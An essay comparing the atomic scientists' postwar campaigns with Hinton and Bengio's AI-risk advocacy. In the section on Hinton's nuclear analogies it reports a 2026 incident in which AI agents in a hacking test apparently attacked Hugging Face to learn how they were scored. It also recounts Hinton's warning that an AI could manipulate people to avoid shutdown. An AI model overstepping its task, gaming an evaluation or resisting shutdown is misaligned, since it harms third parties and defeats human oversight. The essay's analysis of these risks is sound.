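Within a few weeks of Hiroshima, anybody could see what one bomb had done to a city. Japan had surrendered, which removed the main reason for keeping quiet, and the government had published an outline of the science. Scientists who had needed Groves's cooperation to get a letter to the president could soon talk to reporters and members of Congress.

Some of the secrecy continued. When officials released the Franck Report in early 1946, they cut passages for reasons that Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes as partly technical and partly political. On the original, a censor had changed "million" to "thousand" in a sentence about how much more destructive the bomb was than a German rocket. He had also inked out a whole sentence after the explanation that the scientists had built the bomb so fast because they feared Germany.

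Hiroshima proved one part of the physicists' argument, that a single bomb could destroy a city. In June, Franck's committee had admitted that its idea of a demonstration "may sound fantastic", but by the autumn people no longer had to imagine the weapon. The bombing did not show how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb or whether international control could work, so the physicists were still asking people to trust a forecast on those questions.

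Most Americans also did not conclude that the bombing had been wrong, even if they now believed that another war might destroy their own cities. Franck's committee had been certain that once the public knew what the weapon could do, it would support all attempts to make its use impossible. But in a survey that *Fortune* magazine published in December 1945, more than three-quarters of Americans approved of the bombing.

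Compton and Teller look right in hindsight, because the warnings got far more attention once the bomb had destroyed two cities. But the physicists also began to speak in public at almost the same moment, so their experience can't show how much of the attention was due to the bombing and how much to the end of their silence. It helps to set out the combinations:

| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
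| **Before a disaster** | The Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | Hinton and Bengio, since 2023 |
| **After a disaster** | The advisers' report against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | The atomic scientists' movement, from autumn 1945 |

The secret hydrogen bomb report is weak evidence that publicity mattered. Its writers were eminent and its readers all knew about Hiroshima, and Truman still rejected its advice. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb two months earlier, and he might have resisted a public campaign too.

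The newspaper coverage of fission in 1939 is the closest thing in the physicists' history to a public warning before any disaster. Weart mentions sensational stories, some of which raised the possibility of weapons. These stories started no movement to control fission, though no leading physicist was using them to campaign for one.

### Hinton's nuclear accidents

Hinton and Bengio therefore had no exact predecessors among the physicists. They can speak publicly, and no general can lock away their letters. But they began to speak when AI was already in wide use and research was spread across many groups, a much later stage than the one at which Szilard tried to stop publication. The two histories clearly differ here, which fits Ord's (2022) advice to treat the history of the bomb "not as a map to one's destination" but as an account of someone else's journey in a nearby country.

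The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 Hinton compared the situation with AI to the early days of nuclear and chemical weapons, when countries needed global agreements to prevent widespread harm. By November he was comparing it to nuclear power stations. The power station comparison suits his position better, because companies had been selling reactors for years before the famous accidents, just as they have been selling AI.

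The new comparison stems from an event in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents probably attacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

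This was the warning sign that Hinton likened to Three Mile Island in his November *Guardian* interview. Part of a reactor's core melted at the Pennsylvania plant in 1979, but little radiation escaped. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 killed about thirty people within months and contaminated a large area of Europe. Hinton's forecast of an AI "Chernobyl" gives him until the end of 2027. Khaama Press explains that he was talking about the scale of a crisis, not a nuclear accident. (TechRadar applies the Three Mile Island comparison to this future crisis, but Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, and Știrile ProTV both connect it with Hugging Face.)

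Hinton also thinks some good might come of the disaster. He said the world would recover and its leaders would finally come to their senses. When the interviewer asked whom he meant, he said the world's leaders "except Trump", according to 444. Dir.bg's *Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде* reports that he made the same prediction to Channel 4 News. His view is close to what Compton believed in 1945, though Hinton is not recommending the disaster.

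The history of nuclear power gives him some support. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on two conventions, one on warning each other about nuclear accidents and one on sending help. But that history also shows how easily people can ignore a smaller accident. Soviet officials had seven years to learn from Three Mile Island, but by most accounts they regarded it as an American problem. An AI company that thinks its security is better than OpenAI's could easily make the same mistake about Hugging Face.

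More seriously, Hinton's "Chernobyl" might not be evidence for the danger he worries about most. If criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, his forecast would have come true, but the AI would have done what its users wanted. The disaster would show that people can misuse AI, which few experts deny. The Hugging Face attack did far less damage than the disasters Hinton has in mind, but it is better evidence about loss of control, because the agents went after a target outside their test.

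### What experts still dispute

By late 1945 no physicist could credibly doubt that the bomb worked, but some respected computer scientists still doubt that AI could escape human control. LeCun has argued for years that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. On this view, a machine clever enough to be dangerous would need a different design, and engineers could build safeguards into it. This is consistent with Wright's 2026 report that LeCun is confident in how well researchers already understand their models.

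Hinton replies that the limits of today's systems may not last. He told Channel 4 News that the field is approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. He said that if a system much more intelligent than people came to see them as an obstacle to its goals, it could easily get rid of them. In January he had also rejected the idea that somebody could just turn such a system off, because it could manipulate people into keeping it running.

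Hinton's argument doesn't depend on language models being the final design, so LeCun could be right about them and Hinton could still be right about the danger. But it does depend on the more powerful system having goals that conflict with ours and on our being unable to correct it, and LeCun thinks engineers can prevent this. The July attack is evidence against the view that companies could already predict what their agents would do, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because a sceptic can call it a badly secured test and say that people did stop the agents in the end.

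In January 1939 Fermi and Szilard disagreed as much as Hinton and LeCun do now, and Rabi's remark about ten per cent is almost the same as Hinton's about the bus. But the physicists' disagreement began with whether fission releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going, which a laboratory could test. Szilard rented a gram of radium, and by mid-March he and Fermi both knew that the neutrons were there. Hinton and LeCun disagree about a machine that nobody has built, and they can't be certain from tests on weaker systems how it would behave.

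## What did the physicists' postwar campaign achieve?

The atomic scientists' movement had two main political aims. Its members wanted control of atomic energy in the United States transferred from the army to a civilian body, and they wanted international control under a body with authority over individual states. Congress could establish civilian control by passing a law, but international control needed Stalin's agreement, which largely explains why the physicists achieved only the first.

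### The May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass an atomic energy bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The bill came from the War Department. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a general and a private lawyer had worked on it with the Interim Committee, and neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other department had approved it before it went to Congress.

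The bill would have set up a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to do the daily work. In some circumstances, the president could have given both jobs to military men. The commission would have owned all the uranium deposits, plants, patents and technical information connected with fissionable material, which can sustain a chain reaction. Anyone who leaked such information would have risked prison and a fine, but accounts of the penalty differ. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives ten years and $100,000, the museum gives five years and $100,000, and the APS, the American physicists' professional society, gives ten years and $10,000.

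Many Manhattan Project scientists had put up with army secrecy during the war and expected it to end afterward. Under the bill, a physicist who discussed a uranium measurement with a colleague in Paris might have gone to prison. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, who had worked on the first reactor, told Congress that such strict rules would keep young people out of the field. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists also pointed out that a commission with the power to keep secrets could hide its own mistakes. Some of these arguments were about peace and democracy, but the scientists were also defending their working lives, and this probably helped bring so many of them to Washington.

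Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence supported the bill, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Oppenheimer seems to have thought that a flawed law passed quickly was better than months without one, because the laboratories were losing staff and their future was unsettled. Unlike a young scientist at Oak Ridge, he could also expect the new commission to ask for his advice. In the history thesis *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, Drueding (2004) notes that most laboratory heads and government advisers stayed out of the movement. Only six of the 23 delegates at the movement's Washington office that November were thirty-five or older.

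The younger scientists had kept fairly quiet since Hiroshima at the War Department's request. They spoke up when May allowed only one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard mostly from Groves and other supporters of the bill. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Condon had resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos in 1943, after six weeks, because of clashes with Groves over security and living conditions. Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and May agreed to a second day. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that scientists' protests had flooded his committee, and that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

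### The Federation and its lobbying

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites had already formed their own associations. By 31 October people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had come to Washington to join these into the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists in January 1946. It started with a small office and one secretary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* puts the group's membership at nearly 2,500 by 1948, in about twenty local groups. The Manhattan Project's workforce was much larger, but most of those people were builders and plant workers. The Federation never had much money, and as late as 1969 its annual budget was only about $7,000.

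The scientists had knowledge that Congress badly wanted. Few senators knew what a neutron was, yet they were supposed to write a law on atomic energy. In the autumn the Senate created a special committee under Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, with Condon as its adviser. The committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from the scientists, a kind of access that lobbyists rarely get.

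The scientists also found allies with far more members than they had. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a large group of trade unions) all supported civilian control. In the Senate, the Republican Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold up the May-Johnson bill.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of the year. John Snyder, one of his senior officials, had told him that it neglected research into peaceful uses. The scientists' petition also complained that the commission would not have been answerable even to the president, which gave Truman his own reason to dislike the bill. The scientists were not the only reason the bill failed, but its sponsors had meant to pass it quickly, and without the scientists' protests it might have become law before others had read it closely.

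### What the McMahon Act gave them

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945. Condon helped draft it, and its original form represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role, as the Atomic Archive recounts. He also wanted part-time commissioners, because he thought more eminent people would accept the job.

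In February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. Congress became much more interested in secrecy, and the section of the bill headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It gave the scientists their main demand, civilian control of atomic energy. An Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilians took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories on 1 January 1947 and controlled the production of fissionable material and bombs. The commission also built up a system of national laboratories, which employed many physicists.

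But the Act denied them much of the openness they wanted. Its new legal category of "restricted data" covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons and fissionable material, no matter who had discovered it. Anyone who revealed such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty, which the May-Johnson bill had not proposed. The Act also cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. A Military Liaison Committee gave the armed forces a formal way to press their views, and the president could order the commission to hand over weapons.

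The National WWII Museum concludes that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that restrictions on sharing knowledge loosened. The second conclusion seems too generous. In July 1946 the Harvard physicist Wendell Furry, just back from lobbying in Washington, called the atomic bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, The Harvard Crimson).

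The historian Paul Boyer (1998) goes further in *Fallout*, writing that the Act merely "created the appearance of civilian control". The commission did spend much of its effort on making bombs. Still, civilian control made some difference in 1949. The commissioners asked Oppenheimer's committee about the hydrogen bomb, which an army agency under Groves would probably not have done, and three of the five commissioners then advised Truman against it. Truman overruled them, though. The Act also did not require the civilians in charge to agree with the scientists, and in 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance.

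### International control

In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, took charge of a committee to work out what the United States should propose to the United Nations. The committee took on five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the government's dams and power stations in Tennessee. Three more came from large companies, and the fifth was Oppenheimer, who taught the rest nuclear physics and supplied many of the ideas. The government published their work, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that March.

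The consultants started from a problem with inspection. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb. If countries owned such plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. The consultants thought inspectors would fail at this and governments would constantly suspect each other.

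So they proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium mines, and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that could make plutonium in quantity. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. Any country found with its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before that government had bombs. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, and give up its bombs once the system was working.

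In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) describes this report as an important outcome of the debates among American scientists. He is partly right, because the Franck Report had called for international inspection in 1945 and the Federation campaigned for it from the start. But the consultants were working for the State Department, and Oppenheimer was not one of the Federation's leaders.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept the Authority and added two conditions. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. He thought a treaty without penalties would be worthless. The consultants had left penalties out, reasoning that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to rearm or fight whatever the treaty said. The veto was the Soviet Union's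 main protection at the United Nations, where it usually lost votes.

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries should ban atomic bombs, destroy the existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Gromyko's plan required the United States, the only country with bombs, to give them up before controls were agreed. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to accept controls before the Americans disarmed. On 1 July the United States tested another bomb at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific, which did not help the negotiations. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The talks were deadlocked by 1948.

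Oppenheimer later said he had given up hope on the day Truman appointed Baruch. Many historians doubt that the original report would have done better. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and either version would have put foreign managers and inspectors inside a closed country. Baruch's conditions made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but they probably didn't cause the refusal.

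Drueding observes that the scientists wanted international control more than anything else but understood least how to get it. Their experience in Washington was of little use here, because they had beaten the May-Johnson bill by frightening voters and educating senators, and they had no way to reach anyone who could change Stalin's mind.

### Fear and public opinion

The physicists could still reach Americans. In March 1946 the Federation produced *One World or None*, a book of short essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard, Bohr and others. It cost a dollar and sold about 100,000 copies. In one essay the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what the same kind of bomb would do to New York.

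Two months later Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists to pay for more of this. Its eight trustees, chaired by Einstein, hoped to raise $1 million, most of it for the Federation, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and other groups educating the public. The committee's appeal listed six "facts" as accepted by all scientists. One was that other countries could rediscover how to make the bomb, which physicists were well placed to judge. Another was a political opinion, that the only solution was international control and eventually the elimination of war. Oppenheimer had warned his Los Alamos audience against mixing expert judgment with political opinion in this way.

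Boyer shows that the campaign used fear deliberately. Urey opened a January 1946 article in *Collier's* with the words "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago group advised a speaker to scare the audience a little and "incidentally" give them some science. A radio programme described Chicago after an atomic attack, with nobody left to bury the dead. In 1947 a *Reader's Digest* article about an imaginary attack on New York gave an invented count of 389,101 dead and missing.

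Activists expected frightened people to demand international control. Boyer argues that the main effect was probably the opposite, because fear also made people want protection, and the obvious protection was to have more bombs than the Russians. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer's strongest evidence comes from Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign. A year after Truman's decision, Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin* that scientists had tried to frighten people into rationality and had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". He thought they had taught Americans how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way out.

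Some people had expected this. Bohr criticised the fear campaign and wanted more said about how countries might cooperate. Lilienthal, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that Americans had been told almost nothing but horror stories for two years. He had an interest in promoting the commission, but he was probably right that terrified people do not think well.

Boyer shows that the scientists frightened people and that people later supported bigger bombs, but his evidence that the first caused the second is thinner, because much else happened in between. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes the first Soviet test in 1949 as setting off its own strong wave of fear. The Berlin blockade came before that test, and the Korean War began the following year. Boyer himself also blames Soviet policy and anticommunism. Americans might well have wanted a hydrogen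 bomb in 1950 even without the physicists' campaign.

In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that treaties have helped to curb the arms race and prevent nuclear war, and that the danger revived as public pressure declined. If so, frightening people did some good in the long run. Boyer partly agrees, since he also thinks fear of radioactive fallout played a crucial role in winning the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Frightened people may have had a more achievable demand by about 1960 than in 1946. In 1946 the proposed answer was a world authority that Stalin would never accept. By about 1960 a mother worried about fallout in her baby's milk could ask her own government to stop testing bombs in the open air.

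### Loyalty investigations

In June 1946, as the House began to debate the McMahon bill, the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC) started investigating the scientists' movement at Oak Ridge. J. Parnell Thomas, a committee member who soon became its chairman, bitterly opposed civilian control. In *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, the historian Jessica Wang (2001) quotes a magazine article in which Thomas wrote that scientists had a weakness for signing petitions and joining organisations that were often communist fronts.

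Thomas's main target was Condon, who had become head of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. On 1 March 1948 HUAC called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Its report quoted a statement in an FBI letter that he had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which stated that there was no evidence the contacts had anything to do with spying. The committee also objected that he belonged to a society for exchanging published research with Soviet scientists.

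Condon had powerful defenders. The Commerce Department had cleared him a week earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that summer, and Truman greeted him on stage at a scientific meeting. Thomas later went to prison for padding his payroll, but the investigations of Condon continued. In 1951 Condon left the government for a job in industry. In 1954 the navy gave him a security clearance and revoked it within four months. New York University offered to make him head of its physics department, then withdrew the offer amid rumours that it would lose federal money if it hired him.

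Most activists were less well protected than Condon. From March 1947 every federal employee had to pass a loyalty check, and scientists on secret projects also needed a security clearance. In August 1949 the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* reported that the Senate had voted to have the FBI investigate everyone on an Atomic Energy Commission fellowship. The FBI was also watching the Federation. Decades later Wang and others obtained its folders on the group's early years, which the Federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI* calls "quite a stack".

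The suspicion also changed how the movement behaved. In summer 1946, a committee that ran one of its public education groups fired the group's head, Daniel Melcher. Drueding found FBI documents showing that the committee wanted to remove possible communist influence, although it claimed otherwise. Later memos told activists to label their political opinions as opinions, which was reasonable advice about honesty, but activists were now following it partly out of fear.

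Anticommunism doesn't explain the whole decline, which began before most of the public had heard of Condon. Boyer writes that many scientists were drifting away by 1947, worn out by speaking tours and discouraged by the failure at the United Nations. The investigations may better explain why the movement did not recover in 1950, when the hydrogen bomb gave it an obvious new cause. According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, Physics World's review of Wang's book on the period, she argues that events could have gone differently, since the Federation had real influence in the early years.

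### The *Bulletin* and its Clock

The Emergency Committee closed in 1951, and its remaining money went to the *Bulletin*. Einstein and Szilard had wanted to give it to the Quakers, partly because Einstein thought the *Bulletin* had come to publish only neutral information.

Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith had started the magazine in Chicago in December 1945. Rabinowitch edited it until he died in 1973 and wrote more than 100 leading articles. Being neutral probably helped it survive the years when more openly political groups were collapsing. Officials and their critics could both publish in it, as Teller and Bridgman did.

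The *Bulletin*'s best-known product, the Doomsday Clock, began as a cover design in June 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. She chose seven minutes because it looked good. Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and to two in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen devices. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at seventeen minutes, when the Cold War ended. In January 2026 the *Bulletin*'s board set it at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been.

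The Clock is very good at getting the *Bulletin* into newspapers once a year, but it is a poor measurement. Nobody calculates its settings, and it is easy to read too much into them. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, perhaps the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War, the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight because the crisis ended before anyone could move it. The board has also counted climate change since 2007, so a setting from 2026 does not measure the same thing as one from 1953.

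The board now counts AI among the dangers it weighs. The *Bulletin* regularly publishes on AI as a "disruptive technology", and its January 2026 Clock statement listed AI alongside nuclear weapons, biological threats and climate change. The statement mostly describes AI as making other dangers worse, for instance by spreading false information, helping someone design a biological weapon, or becoming part of the systems that control nuclear forces. In it, the board also asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI. The statement gives much less space to loss of control, the danger that Hinton and Bengio stress most.

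### Pugwash

By the early 1950s the scientists had concluded that they would make no progress without talking to their Soviet colleagues, which was impossible while Stalin was alive. After his death in 1953, Rabinowitch and Rotblat began to plan a conference. Before they held one, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement about the hydrogen bomb in 1955 and sent it to Einstein to sign. That April, Russell was on a flight from Rome to Paris when the captain announced that Einstein had died. Russell thought his project was finished, but he found Einstein's signed letter at his hotel.

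Russell chose the eleven signers of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto from the political left and right. They included Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep fission research secret in 1939, and Bridgman, who had argued in 1947 that scientists should not have to answer for the uses of their work. The signers wrote "as human beings, members of the species Man", and called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Russell read the manifesto aloud in London on 9 July 1955, with Rotblat as chair to answer any questions about the physics.

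The meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, because Cyrus Eaton, a businessman born there, offered to pay. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China. Rotblat had thought they would probably quarrel, but they agreed on most of the agenda and decided to continue meeting.

The scientists also argued about whom to influence. Szilard wanted small private meetings aimed at governments, while Rabinowitch preferred somewhat larger ones where scientists could clarify their own thinking. The organisers decided to hold both and to keep big public events rare. People came as individuals, without instructions from their governments, and the meetings were closed to journalists. This was almost the reverse of the 1946 campaign, because the scientists had given up most of their publicity in return for access to people who could talk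 to the Soviet leadership.

Many people in the West thought Pugwash was a Soviet front. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request because the congress was plainly a propaganda exercise, and the committee turned it down. Topchiev then took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal, because he knew that Pugwash would be useless to Moscow if nobody in the West trusted it.

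### The test ban of 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Rotblat worked out from the fallout that the bomb got much of its energy from fission, which meant it produced far more radioactive contamination than the US government had admitted. Later, a survey of children's teeth in St Louis found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that collects in bones.

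Scientists played a large part in the protests that followed, because nobody can see or taste strontium. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal against testing. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* reports that 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks and that the worldwide total later passed 11,000. It also lists Einstein among the signers, although he had died two years earlier. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the country's hydrogen bomb, argued against tests from inside the weapons program.

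The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Underground tests were harder to police because, at a distance, a small one looks much like an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least eight inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet leaders suspected them of wanting to spy. In 1962 scientists at a Pugwash meeting had suggested using sealed automatic earthquake detectors to help resolve this dispute. Their governments discussed the idea but never agreed on a total ban, and the 1963 treaty didn't need the detectors because it still allowed underground tests.

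Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, claims Pugwash was "instrumental" in getting the treaty and gives Rotblat much of the personal credit. Underwood was writing as Rotblat's biographer, and most other accounts spread the credit more widely. In *Looking Back*, Wittner credits Norman Cousins, a magazine editor with no official post, with a critical role and says the Cuban missile crisis gave the effort new impetus. Wittner's larger history, *Resisting the Bomb*, describes a worldwide protest movement that officials first tried to repress and contain and finally had to accommodate.

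In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. He is James Franck's grandson and a veteran campaigner, so he might be expected to claim more for the scientists. He also calls the 1963 treaty an environmental treaty, because it cleaned up the air while the arms race continued through underground testing. The treaty may even have weakened the movement. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* notes that protest fell sharply from the mid-1960s, partly because the treaty helped persuade people that the danger had passed.

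### The missile-defence treaty of 1972

The case for Pugwash is better on missile defence. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began putting interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and it eventually built 64. Defending a city this way gives the other side a reason to build more weapons. Even if each interceptor were certain to destroy one warhead, an enemy with three warheads on each missile could use up all 64 interceptors with 22 missiles, which carry 66 warheads, and everything after that would get through. The United States responded by putting several warheads on each missile, and added thousands of warheads.

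American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues in a small group that met after Pugwash meetings between 1961 and 1975. Paul Doty, an American chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences chaired the group. The Soviet scientists at first found the idea strange because they thought of defence as moral and attack as the problem. Von Hippel says that the Americans convinced the Soviet scientists, who then convinced their leaders, citing *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 study of such contacts by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

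In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited these defences. That September Millionshchikov drafted a report on Pugwash's first fifteen years. A presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quotes him as listing the treaty among six agreements that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. He was not neutral, because he was describing his own work to the academy that funded it. His account is still useful because he was a Soviet insider writing in an internal document at the time, while most claims for Pugwash come from Western members looking back.

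Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign. Their interceptors were expensive and not very good, and the Americans were building a system that might have been better. When the US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities, residents objected, and Congress began to listen to scientists who said the system would be easy to defeat. President Nixon then traded the American system for limits on the Soviet one. The two countries might well have reached some agreement without Pugwash. But Soviet officials had to understand why a missile defence could be dangerous before they would want to limit one, and the Pugwash scientists seem to have taught them that.

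In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista disputes a common view that activist scientists had negligible influence. The book's reviewer in *Physics Today* found his argument powerful and noted that institutions in both the United States and the Soviet Union tended to dismiss scientists as amateurs. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, published in The Atlantic, the University of Chicago political scientist John Mark Hansen makes a much larger claim: the system the atomic scientists fostered helped keep nuclear weapons from being used in war again. This is hard to refute because he claims only that the system helped. Fear of retaliation and luck also helped, and no historian can say how much each contributed.

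### Aims, outcomes and credit

| Aim | Outcome | How much credit the scientists get |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian control in the United States | The McMahon Act of 1946 set up a civilian commission but kept strict secrecy | A great deal, according to the National WWII Museum; Boyer doubts that the control was real |
| International control | The Baruch Plan failed, and the talks were deadlocked by 1948 | Some for the ideas behind the plan; few blame them for its failure |
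| Public demand for control | Wide attention from 1945 to 1947, then public support for the hydrogen bomb in 1950 | Boyer thinks the campaign probably backfired; Wittner thinks public pressure paid off later |
| Contact with Soviet scientists | Regular Pugwash meetings from 1957 | Nearly all of it, with help from Russell and Eaton |
| An end to nuclear tests | The 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests | A share: Underwood stresses Pugwash, and Wittner stresses Cousins and public protest |
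| Limits on missile defence | The 1972 treaty, which lasted until 2002 | Considerable for changing Soviet minds, according to von Hippel, who relies on Evangelista |

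## What have Hinton and Bengio's campaigns achieved?

Hinton and Bengio have asked governments to slow AI development, let outsiders inspect the companies doing it, and create an international body for the most dangerous systems. They campaign mostly by signing statements, advising officials and giving interviews, and Bengio also runs institutions. By late 2026 politicians in many countries were listening to them, and Bengio had helped write part of Europe's rules for AI, but no government had ordered the frontier AI companies to slow down.

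### What they signed

| Statement | What the signers asked for | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2023:** pause letter | All laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No | Yes |
| **May 2023:** extinction-risk statement | The world treats extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Yes | Yes |
| **October 2025:** superintelligence statement | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Yes | Yes |
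| **September 2026:** paper on an intelligence explosion | Governments find out how far AI is automating AI research, prepare ways to limit it, and plan for the effects | Yes | Yes |

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers wanted companies to use a six-month pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. If the companies wouldn't stop, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but none of the big companies paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Hinton was still at Google at the time, and he later told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left.

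The extinction-risk statement came from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, and is one sentence of 22 words. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too, which was easy because it didn't commit them to anything. Even so, it made extinction a respectable subject for politicians. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded that his government was looking at it very carefully, and that November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. But he had met the heads of the same three companies the week before the statement came out, so the scientists may not have been the ones who persuaded him.

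The superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Over 100,000 people signed it, but no government took up the ban. The conditions for lifting it would be hard to apply, because nobody has said who would decide when scientists agree that such systems can be controlled. LeCun already thinks engineers can control them, while Hinton might never be convinced.

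The fourth document, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), is a research paper with 22 authors that describes how AI progress could speed itself up. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. As they take over more of the research, each better system acts like a larger and faster research staff that builds the next one. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

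Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. This is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total effort spent improving it doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress, each doubling of total effort takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. That is about 1.4 times as long when *r* = 0.5, so progress slows, and about 0.7 times as long when *r* = 1.5, so progress accelerates.

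Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress would take about five weeks. They admit that the data are limited and that nobody has enough evidence to rule out a shortage of chips for experiments.

Their requests are much more detailed than the earlier ones. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI is doing, and independent inspectors might work inside some of them, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. Governments could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow, or prepare to pause particular research in data centres. The paper says policymakers "should consider" most of these measures, and warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

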